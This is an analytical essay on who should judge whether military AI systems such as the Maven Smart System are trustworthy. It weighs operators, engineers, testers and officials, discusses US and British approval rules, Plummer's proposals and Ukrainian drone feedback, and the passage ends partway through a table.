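# Who should judge whether military AI systems are trustworthy: operators, engineers or testers

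## What trustworthy means and who could judge it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out vehicles in satellite images, manage the flow of targets and reports, and guide weapons. Somebody has to decide whether each system works well enough for soldiers to depend on it in combat. Nearly everyone in the American debate agrees that military AI should be "trustworthy," but Plummer (2025) asks in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*: "Who gets to define what 'trustworthy' actually means?"

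Plummer, a former US Army officer and defense official, outlined three possible definitions of "trustworthy". Computer scientists and program managers would define it by technical assurance, meaning evidence from design analysis, laboratory tests and security checks that a system meets its requirements. Operators, the service members who use a system on a mission, would judge it by whether it works reliably in the field and whether people adopt it. Lawyers and political appointees would want explainable outputs and a human in the loop. Plummer sides with the operators.

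These answers concern different things. Technical assurance is a kind of evidence, adoption is something users do, and explainability is a feature of the software. So it helps to decide what to judge before asking who should judge it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A hypothetical example is a target-recognition aid, a program that labels each vehicle in drone video as an enemy tank or something else. Its labels are right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in smoke.

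The aid's *trustworthiness* is how far it merits reliance for a given task under given conditions. It merits a good deal of reliance in clear air and much less in smoke, whatever anyone believes about it. *Trust* is a person's belief that the aid merits reliance. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) define trust for military purposes as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks. Some scholars object to using the word for machines, because trust normally involves assumptions about the other party's motives. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, leave out motive and define trust as positive expectations about how the system will behave.

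*Reliance* is acting on a system's output, which a person can do without trusting it. A gunner who doubts the aid may still follow it when four vehicles are closing and there is no time for a second look. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a system gives its operator so much explanation that the operator relies on it because they have no capacity left to do anything else. The number of people who use a system is therefore poor evidence that they trust it, and even weaker evidence that they should.

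Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with actual performance. To see how calibration helps, suppose a soldier without the aid is right 80% of the time in clear air and 70% in smoke. The table shows the number of correct identifications in 100 sightings.

| | 80 in clear air, 20 in smoke | 50 in clear air, 50 in smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 84 | 75 |
| Never follow it | 78 | 75 |
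| Follow it only in clear air | 86 | 80 |

On the smokier battlefield, the soldier who always follows the aid does no better than the one who ignores it. Only the soldier who adjusts their trust in it to the weather benefits. The table also shows that a single accuracy score for the aid would mean little, because the score would depend on how smoky the test was as well as on the software.

Tate (2021) includes users in the definition of trustworthiness in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon. On Tate's account, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people employ it correctly, and that its intended users dependably employ it correctly. Tate gives the example of AI aids for reading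 medical scans, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. The imaginary aid could fail in the same way if its display gave operators no hint that smoke had cut its accuracy to 60%. If Tate is right, laboratory tests without users cannot establish that a system is trustworthy.

Other definitions leave out the user, and some also leave out the battlefield. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) report that the department now follows definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The definition of trustworthiness they give comes from information security and concerns how far a system will preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. The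 aid could fully meet that definition and still mislabel four vehicles in ten. Pomales and Charnetzki also present the institute's broader list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which is the one a soldier would care about.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American system like the imaginary aid is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, and Palantir is its main developer. Maven is a decision support system, which means it recommends targets or actions to a person who decides.

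Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. The software collects data from satellites and other sensors, and computer vision algorithms highlight possible targets for intelligence analysts to review. It then sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval and later stores damage assessments. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes a map that marks potential targets in yellow and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that once a human approves a strike, Maven can send the target data and fire order directly to an artillery unit. With Maven, about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war.

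*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the number of Maven users had doubled since January, from about 50,000. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. These figures measure reliance and speed, not how often Maven's labels were right.

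### What each group sees and what it stands to gain

Operators see how a system performs in field conditions such as smoke, whether it freezes when the data link drops, and whether it saves work or adds to it. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. But they seldom see a system's record outside their own unit, or learn what a vehicle they have already fired on really was. Because they want to complete the mission and survive, they have a strong reason to drop a bad tool, but a weaker reason to drop one that is fast and sometimes wrong when its errors harm someone else.

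Engineers know how the system works internally. They can check whether the training images included smoke, which a soldier can't learn from field experience. They see less of the battlefield, so Maven's contractors sent engineers to exercises and on deployments. On incentives, Tate notes that a vendor wants to know that a system will be profitable and that the liability risk is acceptable. Razin and Alexander say that vendors gain from as much trust as possible, whether or not the system merits it. Probasco's interviews suggest that profit isn't always the only motive, since some companies worked on Maven at a loss or before they had a contract, and employees spoke of a sense of mission. But a firm may also accept a loss in the hope of a larger contract later, and Maven's contract ceiling has since passed $1 billion.

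Independent testers evaluate a system without reporting to the people who build or buy it. The Pentagon's operational test office, for instance, reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. Testers can create conditions such as smoke, repeat a trial, and know what every vehicle is because they put it there. But Razin and Alexander (Alexander works in that office) say testers rarely have access to the code or the model's parameters. AI systems also change after the test ends.

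Pomales and Charnetzki propose a checklist for learning more about the system from how developers built it. Its questions include whether end users helped write the requirements and whether the requirements define what happens beyond the model's safe operating limits. The answers help testers decide what to test. A good score is evidence of a careful process, but someone still has to run the aid in smoke to get the 60% figure. A tester doesn't lose a sale by reporting that figure, but is also little affected if a useful aid reaches the troops a year late.

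Commanders and officials see the whole mission, the law and the budget, but they usually know the software through other people's summaries. Razin and Alexander find that leaders are especially prone to the sunk cost fallacy, putting more resources into a program after repeated failures when they are under pressure for it to succeed. Plummer suspects that lawyers and compliance officers are biased toward making sure someone can take the blame.

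### Fielding, missions and single outputs

Much of the disagreement about who should judge comes from treating three decisions as one: whether the armed forces may field a system, whether a unit should use it on a given mission, and whether to accept a particular output. Tate describes fielding as "a succession of decision points," each of which needs its own argument and evidence. The same is true of decisions made after the system reaches a unit.

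The fielding decision requires evidence across all the conditions the aid will meet, including rare ones, and a judgment about how much error is tolerable. Testers can supply the evidence, and officials have the authority to set the tolerance. A single operator can do neither well. An aid that is right 60% of the time in smoke will get eight or more of ten smoky sightings correct about one time in six. So if many soldiers each saw ten such sightings and learned the right answers, roughly a sixth of them would come away thinking the aid was good in smoke.

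On the day of a mission, the commander and the unit have the advantage because they know the current conditions. The tester may have measured perfectly how much performance drops in smoke and still not know that the enemy is burning oil along the road that morning. But the commander and the unit can't use that knowledge to judge the system if nobody has given them the tester's figure, so a sound decision at this stage depends on information from both groups.

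Whether to accept a single output is another question, because an aid that is right 90% of the time can produce alarms that are wrong half the time. Suppose that one in ten vehicles in a valley is an enemy tank, and that in clear air the aid correctly labels 90% of tanks and 90% of other vehicles. Among 100 vehicles, it will flag 9 of the 10 tanks and 9 of the 90 other vehicles, so only half of its "tank" labels will be right. In smoke, if both rates drop to 60%, it will flag 6 tanks and 36 other vehicles, and only one "tank" label in seven will be right.

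Judging this one vehicle takes local knowledge, such as how many tanks are in the valley or whether a friendly convoy is due at noon. The operator may have that knowledge, but the engineer almost certainly does not. Still, judging the vehicle correctly teaches the operator very little about whether the whole army should have the aid. Tate similarly distinguishes what the Pentagon owes to different people. Commanders and acquisition executives need assurance, meaning enough justified confidence to authorize use. Operators need to rely on the system appropriately, which requires training, familiarity and a well-designed display as well as test data.

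### How the kind of system changes the judgment

The imaginary aid is an image classifier with a fixed list of labels, and it does not learn while in use. This is the easiest kind of military AI to score because every image has a right answer and testers can count the errors. But it can still fail in conditions the test did not cover. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions and then failed after a subtle change. According to a 2026 Military Times article, the program was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence, so a confidence score on the screen is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

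Bloomberg reported a similar weakness in Maven in 2024. The system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and an account on Nordot put its score for tanks in snow at 30%. Those figures are for an old version. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles, and after each update to a classifier, its fitness for fielding must be judged again, at least in part.

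A decision support system built on a language model, which generates text, has no such answer key. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, decision support systems in general take in data, generate insights for particular users, let users build their own displays, automate steps, share information and connect to other military systems. They expect language models to speed up the processing of mission reports and damage assessments. But two different plans can both be sound, and a summary can leave out the one report that mattered even if every sentence in it is accurate.

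Fluent text can also make fabrications hard to notice. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) recall in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* that many early users of ChatGPT trusted its output although it made up citations. The sensible test is whether a staff makes better decisions with the tool than without it. An experienced officer will usually have to grade those decisions, which gives operators a larger part in the evaluation than they have with a classifier.

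Once someone activates them, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Patriot and Aegis, air defense systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators set them to do so. Nobody then has to approve each shot, but a person may still be able to stop one. When Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the operators had the time and the ability to halt both engagements. Razin and Alexander write that the operators let them proceed because their training had taught them to trust the system. Since a person can at most veto a single output, the decisions to field the weapon and to switch it on matter more. If the imaginary aid fired a gun instead of labeling vehicles on a screen, half of its shots in that valley would go at the wrong vehicles, even in clear weather,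 unless somebody intervened. An error rate that a careful operator could tolerate in a decision aid would rule out the weapon. For this reason, some developers leave the final decision to strike to a human operator, as does every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times.

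## Who has the authority to approve military AI today

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), would require three senior Pentagon officials to approve the imaginary target-recognition aid before an American unit could use it in combat if the aid fired a gun by itself. It would not require any of them to review an aid that only labeled vehicles on a screen.

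### Autonomous weapons

The directive requires senior officials to approve most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, once before formal development and again before fielding. Other people also have duties during this process.

| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
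| Legal review | The military service, with the Pentagon's general counsel |
| Testing | The service runs the tests; for major programs and others it oversees, the operational test office approves the operational test plan |
| Certifying that operators are trained | The service |
| Approval before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
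| Use in operations | The combatant commander |

Any one of the three signatories can stop the weapon by withholding approval. Before fielding, they must verify that tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy countermeasures, that trained operators can understand the controls, and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's data and surroundings. The directive's standard is that unintended attacks fall "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." It sets no maximum error rate, so the signatories decide what is acceptable.

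Testers supply much of the evidence but can't approve systems. The operational test office evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the testing standards, and it belongs to the working group that supports the signatories. A contractor's engineers can't join that group, because its members must be federal employees or active-duty service members. Operators don't approve systems either, although the controls must make sense to them.

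Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review. The broadest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Another covers supervised defenses that protect bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attack, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and aircraft, and it would cover Patriot despite the shootdowns of 2003.

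An exemption can depend as much on how the military intends to use a weapon as on what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. With that step, the Altius is in effect a semi-autonomous weapon. If a service planned to remove it, the drone would need the senior approvals. The service classifies the weapon first and can ask the working group for advice, so a program office may settle the classification before any of the three signatories hears about it.

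Updates raise a similar problem. An approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Ten rounds of retraining could each seem too small to require a review but together make the weapon behave quite differently. The directive does require services to keep testing after changes, which should catch some of these differences.

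In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials who sign can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public rule.

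### Software that advises

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, which excludes most decision support software, but the boundary is unclear. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out or prioritize targets for an operator. A targeting aid built into a tank's gun sight would therefore fall under the directive's testing rules, while the same aid running on a laptop at headquarters probably would not. Maven is close to the boundary because it can send fire orders directly to artillery units. According to Just Security, it is equally unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

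Software that the directive doesn't cover still needs approval. An acquisition official decides to buy and field it. An authorizing official signs an authorization to operate, which accepts the cybersecurity risk of running it on a military network. Commanders then decide whether their staffs will use it. None of these approvals means that the software gives good advice in smoke. Maven can therefore operate in combat without the senior review that an untried autonomous drone would need.

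Until June, the framework issued with the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 partly filled this gap by requiring risk assessments and testing for high-impact uses of AI in national security. Trump's memorandum rescinded both the framework and Biden's memorandum, and gave the White House budget office and an interagency committee on national security systems 90 days to write a replacement policy. A rule about who approves software like Maven would fit better in that policy than in the revised directive.

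### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon made many of the steps before approval easier to skip. Its new AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from a statute, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The strategy lists "blockers" for the board to eliminate, including test and evaluation, certification, authorizations to operate, and obstacles in contracting, hiring and data sharing. It also makes the ability to deploy a vendor's latest model within 30 days of its public release a primary criterion in future AI purchases.

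The department's main reason is that "speed wins." It wants small teams to try systems in the field, get feedback from users "within days not years," and send out improved versions quickly. In the June memorandum, Trump added that earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" had slowed adoption and left the military dependent on single vendors, while rivals fielded AI with little regard for human oversight.

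Faster approval can also make soldiers safer. Suppose a new version of the aid is right 80% of the time in smoke, up from 60%. Each month of paperwork leaves soldiers with a tool that makes twice as many mistakes as the new one. But nobody knows that the new version reaches 80% until someone has run it in smoke. The possible safety gain is therefore a good reason to cut delays that produce no information, such as a security office repeating another office's checks, but a weak reason to cut the test itself.

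Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what now comes through. In May it went from one to eight vendors of advanced models on its most highly classified networks. If each released one new model a quarter, evaluators would face 32 a year, or one every 11 days. They argue that rushed evaluation would also slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has worked out how it fails.

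They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had not commented on their status. So by August there was little public evidence on whether the faster process was producing better systems.

The legal criticism is about the board's power to waive rules. A safety rule ordinarily binds everyone until somebody shows why one case deserves an exception. Under Directive 3000.09, for example, a waiver requires an urgent military need, a request from a named senior official and a decision by the deputy secretary. The board, by contrast, exists to remove requirements, and it treats testing as a possible obstacle from the start. A program can ask to be excused from an inconvenient test, which makes oversight negotiable, and the programs in the greatest hurry have the most reason to ask.

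How much the board's waiver power matters depends on which safeguards are set by statute. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons programs before full-rate production, and the board can't waive that, but most AI software is not a major weapons program. Directive 3000.09 and the US requirement for a legal review of new weapons are both department policy. US forces must obey the law of war whatever the board decides, but on paper the board could waive the review that checks whether a weapon can comply. Only a record of its waivers would show how the board has used this power.

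The strategy also requires the chief digital and AI officer to report every month on how fast the priority projects are deploying. The reports go to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and is one of the three officials who approve them before development. So the same person receives monthly reports on speed and judges whether the evidence on failures is good enough. Holland & Knight's summary of the strategy doesn't mention any requirement to report a monthly error rate as well.

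### What NSPM-11 says about assurance

Assurance is one of four "pillars" in the June memorandum, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The definitions are sensible. Robustness, for example, means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions, so an aid that performed badly in smoke would not meet the standard.

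Kane and Chaudhry object that the White House memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. This is true of its assurance pillar, but later sections assign assurance work to specific officials. Within 120 days, the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. By the same deadline, the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence must submit standard AI testing methods to White House officials for review.

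Named officials therefore have to write the methods, but nobody has to certify that a particular system passed. Choosing the NSA, which specializes in codes and computer security, may also tilt the work toward security. The joint strategy's stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and a system can have all three of these security properties without being accurate. The separate test methods could go beyond security, but the memorandum gives no role in writing them to the operational test office, which has the most experience of watching soldiers use new equipment.

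Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain personally accountable for ensuring that AI is not used for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The memorandum contains no equivalent statement about systems that work badly.

It also reduces the developers' control. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An engineer who discovers a dangerous fault after delivery can warn the Pentagon but can't switch the system off. In its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements.

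### What Congress has required

Congress set a slower schedule in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to form a team under the chief digital and AI officer and to develop a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The team was due by June 2026, the framework is due by June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A model deployed today on the 30-day schedule will be in use before the framework exists, and several newer models may have replaced it by the time the assessments are due.

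The same act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Its job is to study where advanced AI is heading, including systems that might match human abilities in general, and to recommend how the Pentagon should adopt and govern them. It does not approve individual systems. The act required the committee to be formed by April 2026 and to report by January 2027.

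*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also make the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds, responsible for ensuring that the systems it covers work in realistic conditions. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only nonstatutory requirements, so it could no longer waive the senior review if the directive became law. This may be the draft's most important practical effect, even though the review itself would change little.

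The House committee's shorter draft left more to the Pentagon and required the department to update its directive while taking many of the same issues into account. On December 8 both chambers released new versions of the act, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they still differed. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, a shared repository for test and evaluation, and an alternative testing pathway for some programs. Until an act passes, the review of autonomous weapons remains a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

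### The British rules

Britain's policy covers a wider range of systems. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, including software that only gives advice. It would cover a British version of Maven and, with lighter checks, a program that schedules truck repairs.

Under JSP 936, each major defense organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers to its head for how the organization applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Project teams assess a system's risks throughout its life. The more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it, and the most serious cases go to ministers. The ministry's general safety rules similarly require a "duty holder," usually a senior commander, to judge personally that the risk to life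 from dangerous activities such as military flying is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

JSP 936, a British defence ministry policy, settles who must accept the risk of using a system, which American rules leave open for decision support software. It doesn't guarantee a good judgment, because the officer who accepts the risk usually belongs to the organization that wants the system. A later government could also loosen the policy. Britain's legal review of new weapons is harder to remove because a protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires it. The United States has not ratified that protocol.

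In both the United States and Britain, commanders and officials give the final approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve the fielding of an American autonomous weapon. For American software that only advises, the acquisition official who fields it and the commander who puts it to use make the decision. In Britain, the decision is made by whoever must accept the risk, from a senior officer up to a minister. Operators, engineers and independent testers can influence these decisions, but neither country requires their signature on the final approval.

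## The case for operators

Plummer wants to give operators a formal part in that approval. He first points to the Pentagon's record of buying equipment that passed its reviews but then failed its users. He recalls targeting systems too complex to deploy widely, logistics software that worked in theory but failed in a war zone, and radios that passed every laboratory test but overheated in the field. He expects AI to fail in the same way unless the Pentagon changes its standard for buying it.

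### Why Plummer puts operators first

Plummer's three definitions of trustworthiness would each lead to different spending. Technical assurance would fund secure development pipelines and protection against data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with a model's training data. Plummer expects the result to be "elegant, secure… and brittle," or, if technical assurance proves out of reach, expensive systems that never fully reach the troops. The lawyers' definition would fund explainability and compatibility with allies. He calls both goals important but doubts that the spending would do much to win a war. The operators' definition would fund interfaces, repeated field trials, tactical data and performance in bad conditions.

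Although a program could in principle satisfy all three groups, Plummer ranks them because they compete and because Pentagon reviewers tend to favor whatever is easiest to measure and defend. A laboratory score is easier to present than a platoon's confidence in a system, so he expects the other groups' standards to prevail unless a rule puts operators first.

He also argues from what operators have at stake. An operator decides in the moment whether to rely on the tool or go back to a laminated checklist, and may die if the choice is wrong. A target-recognition aid that soldiers leave in the truck has no military value, however accurate it is. The danger operators face is a strong reason to let them reject a system, but a weaker one to treat their acceptance as proof that it is trustworthy, because danger motivates soldiers to judge well without giving them the information they need to do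 so.

Plummer says operator trust doesn't have to rest on "vibes" and offers four questions for measuring it. The right-hand column applies them to the imaginary aid.

| Plummer's question | A good answer for the aid |
|---|---|
| Does it perform when networks are disrupted, intermittent or slow? | Labels keep appearing after jamming cuts the link to headquarters |
| Does it reduce mental workload? | The gunner checks fewer images, instead of the same images plus a second screen |
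| Can a unit connect it to other command post systems without an engineering degree? | A sergeant can pass a confirmed label to the artillery's software |
| Does it fail gracefully or catastrophically? | In smoke it shows "unknown" instead of calling a truck a tank |

After a week with the aid, soldiers can answer the questions about workload and integration better than anyone else. They can answer part of the network question, since they see whether labels keep appearing, though not whether the labels stay correct. It is harder for them to judge how the aid fails, because a unit that has used it only in clear weather has not seen it in smoke, and a wrong label that nobody checks looks correct. None of the questions directly covers how often the aid is right. The questions work best as grounds for rejecting a system. Plummer uses them this way, treating a system with a bad answer as untrustworthy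 whatever its accreditation.

### The three proposals

Plummer first recommends that the defense secretary make the chief digital and AI officer a joint "trust arbiter" who reports directly to the secretary. He writes that nobody is currently responsible for trust. The chief digital and AI officer drafts principles, the research and engineering office tests code, the services field the systems, and lawyers worry about compliance. The arbiter would define measures of operator trust, settle conflicts between technical, legal and operational demands, and hold a program back until operators showed confidence in it.

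The officer is an awkward choice because the job now includes reporting monthly on how fast the priority AI projects are deploying, which is a reason to treat high usage as a sign of trust.

Plummer's second proposal is that Congress use the annual defense authorization act to require an operator trust assessment as a milestone for AI systems entering production or deployment. Operators would assess a system early and then repeatedly. He says AI programs can now pass most major reviews without meaningful operator input. That is less true of major weapons, which by law must undergo operational testing, but the assessment would fill a gap for software like Maven.

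Reviewers would weigh the assessment against other evidence, such as cybersecurity and operational test results. This would be hard if soldiers liked an aid that testers found was right only 60% of the time in smoke. The arbiter would presumably have to decide, and might side with the soldiers because Plummer wants operator trust to be "the decisive standard."

Third, he proposes giving units money and looser contracting rules so that they can try out AI systems in the field, adapt them and tell vendors directly what to fix. The 18th Airborne Corps already worked with Maven's developers in much this way. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly recommends recruiting technically skilled people as warfighters and setting up feedback mechanisms "that reward candor." Candor matters because a commander who has sponsored a trial and spent the unit's money on it may not welcome a sergeant's report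 that the system doesn't work.

### Plans without an answer key

The operators' claim is stronger for language models that help military staffs plan. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, accepts reliability as the standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check the vehicle and retrain the model. No such check exists for a plan or a prediction of enemy intent, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation.

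Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can bring closer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, Pfaff would judge the staff and the model together, by how well the combination fits the environment it has to operate in. He divides this fit into three parts, which a river crossing can illustrate. A division staff asks a model where the enemy will cross, and the model proposes a ford in the north.

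- *Representational fit* concerns what the staff can see. The display should show that the northern road has flooded and that the drone images are two days old, without burying both facts under forty others.
- *Inferential fit* concerns the reasoning. The explanation should make sense for this enemy this week, and not merely repeat a pattern from old exercises.
- *Adaptive fit* concerns what happens next. When enemy bridging equipment turns up in the south, the staff and the model should drop the northern theory in time to move the guns.

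Commanders and staffs would rate all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that their understanding of the situation was becoming less accurate. They can do this without knowing beforehand where the enemy will cross. An engineer at the vendor can't make these judgments for them, because half of what needs judging is the staff itself.

Pfaff also cites an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. A more reliable model could therefore make a headquarters perform worse. This automation bias is a reason to evaluate the people who use the software along with the software itself, but it is also a reason to doubt that they should be the evaluators.

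One weakness of the proposal is that operators may get little feedback on their judgments. Pfaff compares trust in such a system to trust in one's own senses, and remarks that predators need not catch all the prey they chase. But a predator knows within seconds whether it has caught anything. A staff might use a planning tool for months, fight one battle with it, and never learn whether the plan it rejected would have done better. The staff may then mistake familiarity with the tool for fit.

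Plans also contain puzzles, which are questions with right answers, such as whether a bridge can carry a 60-ton tank or how many fuel trucks a brigade needs. Testers can score a model on those parts in the ordinary way. Evaluations must also assess how well a plan fits the staff, but fit is a poor replacement for that score, because a plan can suit the staff perfectly and still send the tank over a bridge that can't carry it.

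### How Ukrainian pilots' reports changed a drone

Front-line users in Ukraine have reshaped an AI system. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) follows Nazar Bigun, a physicist who in 2023 founded a volunteer group that came to build 200 small attack drones a month. Pilots at the front told Bigun and his peers that the drones were succeeding less often. One major cause was Russian jamming, which broke the radio link between pilot and drone. In 2024, a Ukrainian official put the hit rate at 30% to 50% for most units flying such drones and as low as 10% for some new pilots, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

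Bigun co-founded NORDA Dynamics in 2024 and spent much of that year testing a prototype that became Underdog, a small module that attaches to other manufacturers' drones. The pilot flies most of the way, places a cursor over a building or vehicle on the screen, and approves the attack. The software then steers the drone into the target without needing the radio link.

NORDA's early modules worked over the last 400 meters, and the first tests used stationary objects. Updates let the software chase moving vehicles. By summer 2025, less than two years later, the fifth version had extended the range to 2,000 meters, so a pilot can hand over control much farther from a jammer. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units by the end of 2025.

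The pilots knew how Russian defenses were beating their drones that season, which nobody in a laboratory knew. Engineers then found the remedy. The TFL-1 guidance module, a second Ukrainian system, took nearly two years to develop, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, but its users can install software updates in minutes. This suggests that exchanges between operators and engineers save the most time when a system needs correcting, so Plummer's field money would probably speed up corrections more than it would speed up the first working version.

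There is less evidence about results than about speed. NORDA posted a list of early hits that included artillery pieces, trucks, radars and a tank, but the list omits misses. The New York Times gives no hit rate for Underdog before and after the updates. DroneXL (2026), summarizing the same investigation, reports a rate above 70% for AI drones from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Those drones are different weapons, and their pilots, targets and jamming may also have differed, so the figure can't show how feedback affected Underdog's hit rate.

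Some soldiers were also less impressed than the sales figures might suggest. A captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The modules can still be worth having, because skilled control is impossible once the link is lost. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that he could not have made one 20-kilometer strike without AI guidance. He was well placed to judge whether he needed the guidance, but less well placed to know what he had hit, which Reuters describes as "what appeared to be a Russian tank."

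### When adoption counts as evidence

Underdog's pilots choose on each flight whether to let the software take over, but American airmen may feel less free to make that choice. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls for an "AI-first force" and a move from "deliberate experimentation" to "enterprise-wide operationalization." *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (Smith, 2026), a staff sergeant's commentary on an Air Force website, opens with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise of an "AI-first warfighting force across all domains." Airmen who have heard this from their leaders can guess that those leaders would welcome survey answers expressing trust in AI.

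Trust in military AI was discussed publicly during the Air Force's annual conference season in September 2026. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that the service's plans depend on whether airmen trust AI, and that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reported on a drone defense panel where Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the defense company Epirus, said that trust becomes crucial when a crew has only seconds to respond. He expected humans to start in the loop and eventually move outside it.

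In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said that simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in the semi-autonomous drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). However, *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) quotes him in the same week favoring the machine over human operators.

Plummer's scheme treats an airman's doubt as a finding about the system, whereas much of this discussion treats it as an obstacle to overcome. These approaches conflict, because a service that trains airmen to be more confident also changes the judgment it is using to assess the system. An exercise avoids this problem if the drone sometimes fails in front of the pilots who will fly with it. A demonstration that always succeeds raises their trust without showing whether it is justified.

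An invented example shows how much pressure from above can distort adoption figures. Half of a large group of units have a version of the target-recognition aid that is good enough to field, and half have one that is not. When units choose freely, 80% of those with the good version keep it, as do 30% of those with the bad one. When commanders press them to adopt AI, those shares rise to 95% and 85%. The table shows what an outsider could infer from one unit's decision.

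| | Units choose freely | Commanders press for adoption |
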